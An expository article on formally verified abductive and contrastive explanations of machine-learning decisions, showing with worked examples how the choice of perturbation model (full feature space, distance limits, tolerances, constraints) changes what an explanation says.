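# How the choice of perturbation model determines what a formally verified explanation says

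## What an abductive explanation guarantees

An abductive explanation is a set of input features whose values provably determine a machine-learning model's decision, whatever values the remaining features take. A feature is a single piece of input, such as an applicant's salary or the brightness of a pixel. Abductive explanations belong to formal explainability, a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to explain individual decisions. The better-known tools LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature matters from the model's outputs on a sample of altered inputs, and they prove nothing about inputs outside that sample. The proof behind an abductive explanation covers every input in a set that somebody has to choose.

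Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant either owns a home or both earns at least 2,000 euros a month and has never missed a repayment. One applicant rents, earns 2,500 euros and has never missed a repayment, so the model approves. Holding salary and repayment record at their actual values guarantees approval whether or not the applicant owns a home. Neither is enough alone, because the model would refuse a renter with a clean record who earned 1,500 euros, and a renter who earned 2,500 euros but had missed a repayment. Now suppose the bank considers only salaries within 100 euros of the applicant's own. All of these are above 2,000 euros, so the explanation needs only the repayment record, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

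### The definitions

Write *κ* for the model, *v* for the input whose decision needs explaining, and *D(v)* for the perturbation domain, the set of inputs over which the guarantee has to hold. A perturbation model is the rule that assigns a perturbation domain to each input. "Any salary at all" and "any salary within 100 euros" are parts of two different perturbation models. A set of features *S* is a sufficient set if

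$$\forall x \in D(v):\quad \big(x_i = v_i \ \text{for every feature } i \in S\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

A set of features *S* is sufficient for the decision on *v* if every input in the domain that agrees with *v* on *S* gets the same decision. The set of all features is always sufficient, since the only input that agrees with *v* on every feature is *v*. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped without losing this guarantee.

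A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can alter the decision when changed within the perturbation domain. Formally, *Y* is a contrastive explanation if some *x* in *D(v)* agrees with *v* on every feature outside *Y* but *κ(x)* differs from *κ(v)*, and no proper subset of *Y* has this property. When salaries can take any value, the loan applicant has two contrastive explanations, salary alone and repayment record alone. When salary is limited to the 100-euro range, only the repayment record remains. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) matches abductive and contrastive explanations to two questions a customer might ask: "Why did I get the loan?" and "Why didn't I get the loan?"

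### One decision, several explanations

A decision can have more than one abductive explanation. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives the example of a model that decides on university admission from four yes-or-no features: work experience (*w*), first-time application (*f*), a passed entrance exam (*e*) and a sufficient grade average (*g*). The model computes a probability and admits anyone at 0.5 or above. The decision to admit a student with all four features has three abductive explanations: {*w*, *g*}, {*w*, *f*, *e*} and {*f*, *e*, *g*}. Each set guarantees admission whatever the values of the other features, but would not if any feature were removed from it.

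The three sets can differ in length because an abductive explanation only has to be subset-minimal, meaning that dropping any feature would make the set insufficient. Only {*w*, *g*} is also cardinality-minimal, meaning that no sufficient set has fewer features. A reader who receives {*f*, *e*, *g*} therefore should not conclude that the decision needed three features or that work experience was irrelevant. The number of alternative explanations can grow quickly. For one congressman's record of 16 votes, which a similar model classified as Republican, Shih and colleagues counted 30 abductive explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each.

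The standard definition also guarantees only the decision, not the confidence behind it. The admitted student's probability is 0.997. If *w*, *f* and *e* stay fixed but the grade average fails, it drops to 0.564, which is still just enough for admission. The set {*w*, *f*, *e*} remains a correct explanation because the decision does not change. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) starts from this gap and looks for explanations of the confidence as well.

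### Finding an explanation with a verifier

Listing every possible input works for the admissions model, which has only 16, but not for a neural network with hundreds of numerical inputs. For such a network, we can use a verifier, a program that takes a model and a perturbation domain and tries to prove that the model makes the same decision throughout the domain. The verifier either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in the domain that gets a different decision), or ends without an answer.

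Verifiers for neural networks commonly compute bounds, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes. The network gives every class a score and chooses the class with the highest. The verifier computes a lower bound, valid for the whole domain, on the chosen class's lead over its closest rival. If the bound is above zero, no input in the domain can change the decision, and the proof is complete. Otherwise, the bound may just be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, for instance by whether a given unit in the network is on or off, and tries again on each.

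The usual way to get from a verifier to an abductive explanation is the deletion algorithm. It begins with all features fixed at their actual values and goes through them one at a time. At each step it frees the next feature, together with all those it has already managed to free, and asks the verifier whether the decision can now change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the feature stays free. If a counterexample turns up, the feature goes back to its actual value for good. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, the description of a system that explains image classifiers in this way, illustrate the procedure on an input with nine features, with the verifier's answers made up for the purpose:

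| Feature tested | Features free during the test | Verifier's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | proof | stays free |
| 2 | 1, 2 | proof | stays free |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | proof | stays free |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | counterexample | fixed |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | counterexample | fixed |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | proof | stays free |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | proof | stays free |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | counterexample | fixed |
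| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | proof | stays free |

The explanation is {4, 5, 8}. It is sufficient because the last proof, in the row for feature 9, covers exactly the case in which those three features are fixed and the other six vary freely. None of the three can be dropped. When the algorithm tested feature 4, for example, it found a counterexample with only features 1, 2 and 3 also free. Features 6, 7 and 9 were freed later, but freeing more features only adds inputs to the check, so the counterexample is still among them. The same property explains why testing features one at a time is enough. Marques-Silva (2022) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that adding a feature to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. If any smaller subset of {4, 5, 8} were sufficient, then a subset missing just one feature would be too, and the algorithm has ruled those out.

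Each fixed feature also comes with a counterexample, an input on which the model makes a different decision. An overseer (a person responsible for approving, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system) might well find these counterexamples as informative as the explanation.

The order in which the algorithm tests features affects which explanation it finds. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, ran it on small networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. When it worked from the top left corner to the bottom right, it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre produced a second explanation, and starting with the dark pixels produced a third. All three are correct, but they conceded that the first gives no reasonable hint of why the network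 chose that digit. *VERIX* therefore starts with the pixels to which the network's confidence is least sensitive. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that deleting features in a chosen order is still the usual method for neural networks.

A different problem arises when a verifier stops without an answer. *FAME* (2026) calls a verifier sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. The guarantee depends on soundness. Without completeness, the deletion algorithm has to treat an undecided test like a counterexample and fix the feature, so the result is still a sufficient set but may be larger than necessary. In a nine-feature example that De Palma and colleagues computed on a network trained with breast cancer data, the verifier found a counterexample for feature 6 and ran out of time on features 7 and 9. The standard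 algorithm returns {6, 7, 9}, although 7 and 9 may not belong there. De Palma and colleagues propose reporting such features separately as unknown and leaving them free in later tests. With this change they find counterexamples even for networks with hundreds of thousands of units, where complete verification is infeasible in practice. For large networks, then, a so-called abductive explanation is often, strictly speaking, only a sufficient set.

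### How the two kinds of explanation determine each other

All the contrastive explanations of a decision can be worked out from all its abductive explanations, and the reverse is also possible. One set hits another if they share at least one feature. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Their result adapts a theorem that Raymond Reiter proved in the 1980s about diagnosing faulty equipment.

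For the admitted student, a set needs at least two features to hit all three abductive explanations, {*w*, *g*}, {*w*, *f*, *e*} and {*f*, *e*, *g*}. Five pairs do so: {*w*, *f*}, {*w*, *e*}, {*w*, *g*}, {*f*, *g*} and {*e*, *g*}. Shih and colleagues' table of all 16 applicants confirms that reversing any of these pairs leads to rejection, while reversing *f* and *e* does not. Reversing any single feature also leaves the student admitted, which is hard to see from the three abductive explanations alone.

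To prove the relation, suppose first that a set *S* contains no feature of some contrastive explanation *Y*. Fixing *S* then leaves all of *Y* free, so the decision can change and *S* is not sufficient. Now suppose that *S* is not sufficient. Then some counterexample agrees with *v* on *S*, and the features on which it differs from *v* must include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with *S*. The argument holds for any domain, as long as both kinds of explanation use the same one. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves the relation explicitly for domains limited by distance. Changing the perturbation domain therefore changes both lists together, and we can't reliably infer a contrastive explanation in one domain from an abductive explanation in another.

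The relation also yields a method for finding an explanation with the fewest possible features. The program keeps a list of feature sets, initially empty, and computes a smallest set that hits every set on the list. The verifier then checks whether this candidate is sufficient. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program adds the set of features that the counterexample altered to the list and computes a new candidate. The first candidate to pass is a smallest explanation, because every sufficient set must hit every set on the list and no smaller set does.

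Searching for the fewest features can take a very large number of rounds, whereas the deletion algorithm calls the verifier once per feature. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva compared the two on twelve small data sets. On a hepatitis data set with 19 features, deletion gave explanations of 11.4 features on average in 0.06 seconds, and the search gave 9.4 features in 2.9 seconds. On three of the twelve data sets, the search did not finish all the cases within half an hour. For the digit images, it produced no result within an hour. Most work on neural networks has therefore settled for explanations from which no feature can be dropped.

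### Where the idea came from, and what it left open

Two research teams arrived at the idea independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche published theirs in 2018, and the refused loan application was one of their motivating cases. They translated a classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that gives the same answers as the classifier. From the diagram they read off what they called prime-implicant explanations, after the logic term for an irreducible set of conditions that guarantees a result. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva posted their paper late in 2018 and published it in 2019. They wrote a neural network as a system of constraints and used a general-purpose solver as the verifier. Their word "abductive" comes from abduction, which means reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. Some later authors prefer "sufficient reason", and *On Formal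 Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats all three terms as synonyms.

Both teams let the free features take any value, so their perturbation domain was the full feature space, including combinations that could not occur in the world. This choice is barely noticeable with four yes-or-no features but drastic with 784 pixels, because nearly every combination of pixel values is visual noise that no camera or pen would produce, and the explanation has to hold for all of them. The digit explanations of 2018 kept about 64 per cent of the pixels on average. Wu and colleagues objected that allowing every possible input is neither necessary nor realistic. Marques-Silva, one of the founders of the approach, acknowledged the criticism in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), writing that in many situations not all inputs are realistic.

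Researchers have since proposed several other perturbation models:

- An epsilon-ball contains all inputs within a distance epsilon of the given one, under a stated measure of distance.
- A constraint-aware explanation, the subject of *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024), has to hold only for inputs that satisfy stated rules about which feature values can occur together.
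- A probabilistic explanation gives up certainty and keeps the decision with at least a stated probability when the other features come from some distribution.
- Semantic perturbations are changes described by their meaning, such as a synonym, a change of lighting or a removed object.

None of these alternatives has replaced the full feature space. Among papers from 2026, *Beyond Explaining Predictions* still lets the free features take any value, while *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* uses the epsilon-ball to define a sufficient explanation. Both prove their results, but an overseer who reads only the list of features cannot tell which guarantee applies. The questions are how much the choice of perturbation model changes that list, and whether any choice gives an overseer the information they need about the model.

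## Mathematical results: enlarging or shrinking the set of allowed inputs

In the loan example, the explanation lost a feature when the bank considered a narrower range of salaries. More generally, when a perturbation domain shrinks, an explanation may be able to lose features, but it never needs new ones.

### Comparing two domains

Let *D′* be a perturbation domain contained in a larger domain *D*, and let *S* be a sufficient set on *D*. Any input in *D′* that agrees with *v* on *S* is also in *D*, so the model gives it the same decision as *v*. Therefore, *S* is also sufficient on *D′*.

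An abductive explanation *S* on *D* may include features that are unnecessary on the smaller domain *D′*. Running the deletion algorithm on *D′*, starting from *S* instead of the full list of features, removes them and leaves an abductive explanation for *D′*. Every abductive explanation for *D* therefore contains at least one for *D′*. The containment is reversed for contrastive explanations. If changing the features in *Y* can alter the decision within *D′*, the altered input is also in *D*, so every contrastive explanation for *D′* contains one for *D*.

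The smallest sufficient set on *D* is still sufficient on the smaller domain *D′*, so the shortest explanation never gets longer as the domain shrinks. A tool may not return the shortest explanation, though, so the one it returns can have more features on *D′* than on *D*.

These results require one domain to lie inside the other. Suppose one auditor of the loan model allows any salary but takes the applicant's clean repayment record as certain. A second auditor allows any repayment record but only salaries within 100 euros of the stated one. Both let home ownership vary. The first auditor's only abductive explanation is the salary, and the second's is the repayment record. Both explanations are correct for the same model and applicant, but they share no features. An auditor who wants a guarantee for both domains can fix both features, but cannot infer either explanation from the other.

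In many comparisons of practical interest, neither set of allowed inputs contains the other. For example, an epsilon-ball around a photograph includes unrealistic images and excludes many realistic photographs because their pixel values are too far from the original's. The proof above doesn't apply to such pairs of sets, and the only way to find out how their explanations differ is to compute both.

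### Explanations limited by distance

Epsilon-balls around the same input, with the same measure of distance, always lie one inside another, so the proof does apply to them. Huang and Marques-Silva introduced the corresponding explanations in 2023 under the name of distance-restricted explanations. These are abductive explanations whose perturbation domain is an epsilon-ball:

$$D(v) = \{x : \|x - v\| \le \varepsilon\},$$

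where ε stands for epsilon and the double bars for the distance between two inputs.

The change was mainly practical. A counterexample in an epsilon-ball is a nearby input that gets a different decision. Robustness researchers call this an adversarial example, and they already had good tools for finding one. Huang and Marques-Silva used one of these tools as the verifier to explain decisions of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 units. Earlier methods could handle networks with about 20 units.

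The definition leaves the measure of distance open. The largest-coordinate distance is the biggest change in any one feature, so every feature can move by up to epsilon regardless of the others. The summed distance adds up the changes in all features, so epsilon limits their total. A third measure counts how many features changed. If epsilon is the number of features, the counting distance allows every input, so the full feature space is a special case.

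Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the definition with a model that takes three numerical features. The model gives decision 1 if *x*₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4*x*₁ ≥ *x*₂ + *x*₃, and decision 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1), which gets decision 1.

At this input, 4*x*₁ is 4 and *x*₂ + *x*₃ is 2, so the margin is 2. Under the largest-coordinate distance, lowering *x*₁ by ε reduces the margin by 4ε, and raising *x*₂ or *x*₃ by ε reduces it by ε each. A set of fixed features is sufficient exactly when the free features cannot reduce the margin by more than 2 in total. Requiring *x*₁ to stay between 0 and 2 does not change which sets are sufficient. That requirement can fail only if *x*₁ is free and ε is at least 1, and by then lowering *x*₁ can already reduce the margin by more than 2.

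| Fixed features | Margin the free features can use | Sufficient for ε up to |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6ε | 1/3 |
| 2 alone, or 3 alone | 5ε | 2/5 |
| 2 and 3 | 4ε | 1/2 |
| 1 alone | 2ε | 1 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | ε | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | no limit |

The next table lists the explanations at each epsilon. The contrastive explanations follow from the hitting relation, and the last column gives the abductive explanations under the summed distance.

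| ε | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Abductive, summed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/3 | the empty set | none | the empty set |
| above 1/3, up to 2/5 | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} | the empty set |
| above 2/5, up to 1/2 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | the empty set |
| above 1/2, up to 1 | {1} | {1} | {1} |
| above 1, up to 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} | {1} |
| above 2 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

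Under the summed distance, the worst case is to change a single free feature by the full ε, choosing the one that reduces the margin most. This reduces the margin by 4ε if *x*₁ is free and by ε if it is not, so the explanation changes only at ε = 1/2 and ε = 2. Huang and Marques-Silva worked out one case, the summed distance with ε = 1, and their answer of {1} agrees with the table. The largest-coordinate distance also gives {1} at ε = 1. At ε = 1.5 the two distances give different explanations, because under the largest-coordinate distance *x*₂ and *x*₃ can both rise by 1.5 and together exceed the margin.

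The table also shows that the general proof guarantees little about individual features. Features 2 and 3 form an explanation at 0.45, appear in none at 0.8, and appear again at 1.5. A wider range can also produce a shorter explanation, even with the same model and input. If the deletion algorithm tests the features in the order 1, 2, 3, then at 0.45 it frees feature 1 and ends with {2, 3}. At 0.8 it cannot free feature 1, and it ends with {1}. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) construct a more extreme case in *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, an extended treatment of the same idea. At a summed distance of 1, feature 2 is enough to guarantee the decision, so it is an abductive explanation by itself. At 1.5 the only abductive explanation is {1, 3}, which does not include feature 2.

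The number of distance-restricted abductive explanations can fall as epsilon grows, although Huang and Marques-Silva remark that it never decreases. In their own example, counting the empty set as one explanation, the numbers under the largest-coordinate distance are successively 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1. The formal result that follows the remark is correct: if changing a set of features can alter the decision at a small epsilon, changing the same set can alter it at any larger one. But this result doesn't concern the number of explanations. Izza and colleagues add the matching result for sufficient sets, which follows from applying the proof given above to epsilon-balls. The number of sufficient sets never increases as epsilon grows, but they reword the remark to say that it never decreases. In the example, all eight possible sets are sufficient for epsilon up to 1/3, and only one is sufficient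 above 2.

### The units are part of the choice

Using an epsilon-ball also means choosing a scale for each feature. For example, recording the first feature in quarters changes its value at the input from 1 to 4 and the condition to "the first feature is at least *x*₂ + *x*₃", but the model makes the same decisions as before. A change of ε in any feature can now reduce the margin by ε, so the three features are interchangeable. The explanation is the empty set for ε up to 2/3, any single feature up to 1, any pair up to 2, and all three features beyond that. At ε = 0.8, {1} was the only explanation in the original units, but in the new units {2} and {3} are explanations too.

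Explanations on the full feature space do not have this problem with units, because "any value" means the same in every unit. The problem is small for pixels, which share a brightness scale, but serious for a table with columns for age, income and blood pressure. A common remedy is to rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, but the result then depends on the minimum and maximum chosen for each column. One very rich applicant in the data can raise the maximum income, so that the same rescaled change represents a larger change in income for every applicant.

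### When no feature needs to be fixed

For every epsilon up to 1/3, the explanation in the worked example is the empty set, because every input in the ball gets the same decision and no feature needs to be fixed. Izza and colleagues note that the hitting relation still holds in this case, because there are no contrastive explanations and the empty set trivially hits all of them.

An empty explanation proves that the decision is robust, which an overseer may value. If the features are sensor readings with a known measurement error, and epsilon is at least that large, measurement error can't have changed the decision. But an empty explanation is useless as an account of why the model decided as it did. *FAME* describes all features as irrelevant in this case, which is true only for inputs in the domain. All three features matter to the example model, and the first counts four times as much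 as either of the others. A model that gave decision 1 to every possible input would also get an empty explanation, so a reader who saw only the explanations could not tell the two models apart.

At the same epsilon, the explanation can be empty for one input and not for another. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) train a simple classifier on five data points with a single feature. It switches from decision 0 to decision 1 when the feature reaches about 0.695. For the input 0, the explanation is empty at an epsilon of 0.5 and contains the feature at 0.7. For the input 0.7, another training point, the explanation contains the feature even at an epsilon of 0.01, because the input is so close to the switch. Any model that divides a continuous range between two decisions has inputs arbitrarily close to the dividing line, so no epsilon above zero gives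 an empty explanation for every input. This is one reason Izza and Marques-Silva are sceptical of attempts to certify a whole model as robust, though they still recommend using robustness tools to compute explanations.

At the other extreme, a verifier's loose bounds can lead to an explanation that lists every feature. *FAME* applies much the same margin calculation as the worked example to neural networks, looking for the largest group of features whose combined contribution to a rival class stays within the margin. If the bounds for the domain leave no margin even before any feature moves, the method cannot free any features, whether or not the model depends on all of them. According to *FAME*, avoiding this requires choosing the perturbation domain carefully.

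A very small epsilon may give an empty list and a very large one may give a full list, and the theory gives no reason to prefer a particular value in between. Huang and Marques-Silva say that the choice depends on how many inputs the explanation should cover, or on how much robustness the user wants. Izza and Marques-Silva ask a related question: at which values of epsilon do the explanations change? Knowing those values would be more informative than fixing epsilon in advance. A sufficient set stays sufficient at every smaller epsilon, so the largest epsilon at which it is sufficient describes its behaviour at all distances. "Feature 1 is enough for any change up to 1" is more useful than "feature 1 is enough at 0.8", although finding the limit takes extra calls to the verifier.

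### Letting the named features vary

So far, the features in the explanation have stayed at their exact values, and the perturbation domain has applied only to the other features. This is strange for numerical features. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, a paper on explanations that tolerate small variations, gives the example of a diagnosis explained by a blood pressure of 140.0. The guarantee does not cover a patient with a reading of 140.1, even though the difference could be a measurement error.

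The general remedy is to replace "has its actual value" with a looser condition. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) formalises this with explanation functions, which give the condition each named feature must meet. In a decision tree, for instance, the condition can be the test that the input passed. The paper focuses mainly on functions for which a sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added, since the usual algorithms depend on this.

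Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from an ordinary abductive explanation *S* and look for a set of allowed values *E*ᵢ for each named feature, always including the actual value, such that

$$\forall x:\quad \big(x_i \in E_i \ \text{for every } i \in S\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

Each *E*ᵢ has to be as large as possible, meaning that adding any other value would break the guarantee. One example is a model that grades students. The score is the higher of the mark for an optional project and the sum of 0.3 times the quiz mark, 0.6 times the exam mark and 0.1 times the homework mark. All marks run from 0 to 10. A score of at least 9 earns an A, and one of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project scores 8 and gets a B. One abductive explanation consists of the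 quiz mark of 5 and the project mark of 8. With these fixed, the score is at least 8 because of the project, and at most 8.5 even with perfect marks in the exam and homework.

To inflate this explanation, the algorithm raises the quiz mark in steps of 0.2 and checks the guarantee each time. At 6.6 the best possible score is 8.98, which is still a B, but at 6.8 it would be 9.04, which is too high. The quiz mark can fall to 0 because the project mark alone secures the B. The algorithm then widens the project mark, and the finished explanation is that any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 together with any project mark from 7 to 8.8 gives a B. This is more informative than the original explanation, which could suggest that a quiz mark of exactly 5 had helped to earn the grade.

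The method also works for categorical features. In another example, a model rates a young driver with a red car as an accident risk, and the explanation includes both age group and colour. Inflating the explanation shows that the rating would be the same for a senior driver and for a blue, green or black car. Changing either feature to one of the remaining values, by making the driver a middle-aged adult or the car silver or white, reverses the decision.

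Inflation enlarges the set of inputs to which the guarantee applies without changing the list of features. Izza and colleagues measured the enlargement on 35 data sets for random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. On average, inflation multiplied the number of inputs an explanation covered by between 5, on data about repeat offending, and 5 × 10³⁸, on a data set with 40 features. The gains for the separate features multiply, which makes the second figure less remarkable. Inflation took 7.72 seconds on average.

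The allowed ranges depend on the order in which the algorithm widens the features. In the three-feature example, the explanation over the full feature space contains all three features. If the algorithm widens *x*₁ first, *x*₁ can take any value from 0.5 up to but not including 2, but then neither *x*₂ nor *x*₃ can exceed 1. If it widens *x*₂ first, *x*₂ can go up to 3, but then *x*₃ cannot exceed 1 and *x*₁ cannot fall below 1. Both sets of ranges are correct, and neither can be widened further, but a reader would think *x*₁ has plenty of room to fall after seeing the first set and none after seeing the second.

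*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) addresses the problem that widening one feature's range can leave less room for the others. Its Onestep method computes each limit directly by optimisation instead of testing a series of small steps. Its Twostep method initially restricts how far some features can widen, to leave room for the others. On 12 data sets, Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.60 per cent more inputs than Onestep's, with 55.65 per cent more computing time. The user still has to accept some division of the available room, since the model does not determine one.

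### Choosing the tolerance in advance

*Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* reverses the procedure. The user first sets a tolerance δᵢ for each feature, such as the known error of a blood-pressure monitor. The algorithm then looks for a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision as long as each named feature stays within its tolerance, whatever values the others take. In distance-restricted explanations, by contrast, the named features are fixed and the others can vary within a limit.

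Unlike inflation, a tolerance can change which features the explanation names. If each feature in the three-feature example can range from 0 to 2 (a largest-coordinate distance of 1), holding *x*₁ at exactly 1 is just sufficient, because *x*₂ and *x*₃ can total at most 4 and 4*x*₁ is also 4. With a tolerance of 0.1, *x*₁ may fall to 0.9 and 4*x*₁ to 3.6, so the explanation needs a second feature, either *x*₂ or *x*₃. At zero tolerance, {1, 2} is still a sufficient set but *x*₂ is superfluous, so the paper is only half right to assert that an explanation with a tolerance is always an ordinary abductive explanation as well.

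With a tolerance, there may also be no explanation. Fixing every feature exactly always guarantees the decision, but fixing every feature to within 0.4 does not in this example, because *x*₁ could be 0.6 while *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1.4. The algorithm first checks for such a case and stops if it finds one. That outcome is useful to an overseer because it means that errors within the stated tolerance could have changed the decision.

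The paper compares the two approaches on a network that classifies types of glass by their chemical composition. The inflated explanation had wider ranges overall but required potassium to keep its exact value. The explanation with a tolerance gave every named feature a margin of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and covered 43 per cent of the area of the inflated one. It also took far less computation, since inflating can take hundreds of calls to the verifier.

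The same method can explain decisions for groups, such as several patients with similar records and the same diagnosis. The algorithm averages the members' features, checks that the model makes the same decision for the average, and explains that decision. The tolerance for each feature is a chosen multiple of its standard deviation within the group, so features that vary more are allowed to change more. In one illustration, the group consists of three images of a handwritten digit and the multiple is 0.3.

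The guarantee covers less than the name suggests. The standard deviation is a kind of average distance from the mean, so the members cannot all lie within 0.3 standard deviations of it unless they are identical. For every pixel in the explanation whose brightness differs between the three images, at least one image is outside the tolerance. The proof covers inputs close to the average image, which may not look like anything a person would write. The group explanation may still pick out the right features in practice. In the paper's experiments, it matched the average importance of features across the group's members better than SHAP and LIME did, but this is a statistical finding that the proof does not support.

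### Conditions that link several features

No collection of ranges for separate features can express a rule such as "4*x*₁ is at least *x*₂ + *x*₃", because the rule's boundary is a slanted plane and ranges only produce boxes. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows an explanation to be any logical formula that guarantees the decision. For the three-feature model, the formula could be the model's own rule, which covers every input with decision 1.

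These formulas come from the verifier's proof. The statement "the input is exactly *v*" contradicts the statement "the network gives a different decision". Craig interpolation uses the proof of this contradiction to derive a third formula, which follows from the first statement and still contradicts the second. Every input that satisfies this formula therefore gets the same decision as *v*, and the formula usually covers far more inputs than *v* alone. For a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features, the method found a condition relating age to cholesterol that closely follows the network's boundary between high and low risk.

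More general explanations were longer. For the heart-attack network, an ordinary abductive explanation had 8.1 conditions on average and fixed 62 per cent of the features at their exact values. An explanation with separate ranges had 9.3 conditions and fixed 21 per cent. The basic interpolation method fixed none and was the fastest of the three at 0.04 seconds, but its formulas had 51 inequalities on average. Labbaf and colleagues shortened the formulas from one variant to 3.8 inequalities, but this took about 17 seconds per input. For a network that reads handwritten digits, their formulas had at least 209 inequalities, and attempts to shorten them did not finish within the two-hour limit.

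The variants of interpolation also give different results. The most cautious variant often returned only the original input, while the most permissive produced formulas with more than 67,000 inequalities for the digits. Labbaf and colleagues checked whether the formulas covered more inputs than the separate ranges did, and found that each covered some inputs that the other missed. As with the two loan auditors, this means neither explanation is more general than the other.

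## Mathematical results: counting only inputs that can occur

An explanation over the full feature space has to hold even for inputs that could never occur. Marques-Silva gives the example of a model that classifies animals by features such as their zoological order and whether they have wings. Elephants do not have wings, but the full feature space contains winged elephants. If the model classifies a winged elephant differently from an ordinary one, the explanation for the ordinary elephant may have to include its lack of wings.

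Some impossible inputs come from the way a model represents its data. In *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) describe a tree that approves a loan if the applicant earns at least 40,000 dollars a year, or earns at least 30,000 and has repaid an earlier loan. The tree uses three yes-or-no features: "at least 40,000", "at least 30,000" and "repaid a loan". Bob earns 20,000 and has repaid a loan, so the tree refuses him. If the three features can vary independently, one contrastive explanation is the 40,000 feature alone. But changing only that feature would mean that Bob earns at least 40,000 and less than 30,000, which is impossible.

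### Rules about which inputs are possible

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, proposed checking explanations only on inputs that satisfy known rules. Let *C(x)* mean that the input *x* satisfies all of them. A set of features *S* is then sufficient if

$$\forall x:\quad \big(x_i = v_i \ \text{for every } i \in S\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \big(C(x) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)\big).$$

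This is the usual definition of a sufficient set, with the inputs that satisfy *C* as the perturbation domain. A constraint-aware explanation is a sufficient set of this kind from which no feature can be dropped. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "the patient takes A and does not take B" shortens to "the patient takes A".

Gorji and Rubin considered models with yes-or-no features and two possible decisions. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to any model that a logical formula can represent. They also extended it to contrastive explanations, for which the altered input must satisfy the rules too.

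Gorji and Rubin show that the simpler remedy of making the model refuse every impossible input has the opposite effect when the decision to explain is an approval, because every impossible input then becomes a counterexample. Their example is a decision tree that predicts whether a patient will recover well from a head injury. The tree represents age by seven yes-or-no features, one for each age band, and treats other categories the same way. Without any rules about which inputs are possible, one patient's favourable prediction has a single explanation with four conditions: the patient is not in age band 6, is not in age band 7, and has particular results for motor response and pupils. The rule that everyone belongs to exactly one age band allows a shorter explanation, that the patient is in age band 1 and has the same two results. If the tree instead gives every impossible patient an unfavourable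 prediction, the only explanation includes a condition for every age band and every value of the other categories.

The rules in the head-injury example follow from the encoding, but Marques-Silva notes that in most cases nobody knows the rules in advance. Yu and colleagues learn them from the training data. Their program removes the column of decisions, treats each feature in turn as the decision, and searches for if-then rules that predict it without exception in that data. The learned rules can still have exceptions elsewhere, although they were right for about 99 per cent of held-out cases.

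An overseer can also find out which rules an explanation depends on. The program drops the rules one at a time and checks each time whether the explanation is still sufficient. The rules it cannot drop are assumptions behind the guarantee, and a person who knows the subject can judge whether they are true.

### Shorter abductive explanations, longer contrastive ones

The inputs that satisfy the rules are a subset of the full feature space, so the general results about smaller domains apply. Gorji and Rubin proved the result for abductive explanations for their models, and Yu and colleagues proved the result for contrastive explanations. Rules can therefore make the shortest abductive explanation shorter and the shortest contrastive explanation longer, but never the reverse.

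Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a model of census data that works through three steps:

1. If the person is married, it predicts an income of at least 50,000 dollars.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, it predicts less than 50,000.
3. For everyone else, it predicts at least 50,000.

The model predicts an income below 50,000 for a separated man whose relationship is recorded in the census as "not in family". Over the full feature space, the explanation must include his marital status, relationship and sex, and changing any one of them can reverse the prediction.

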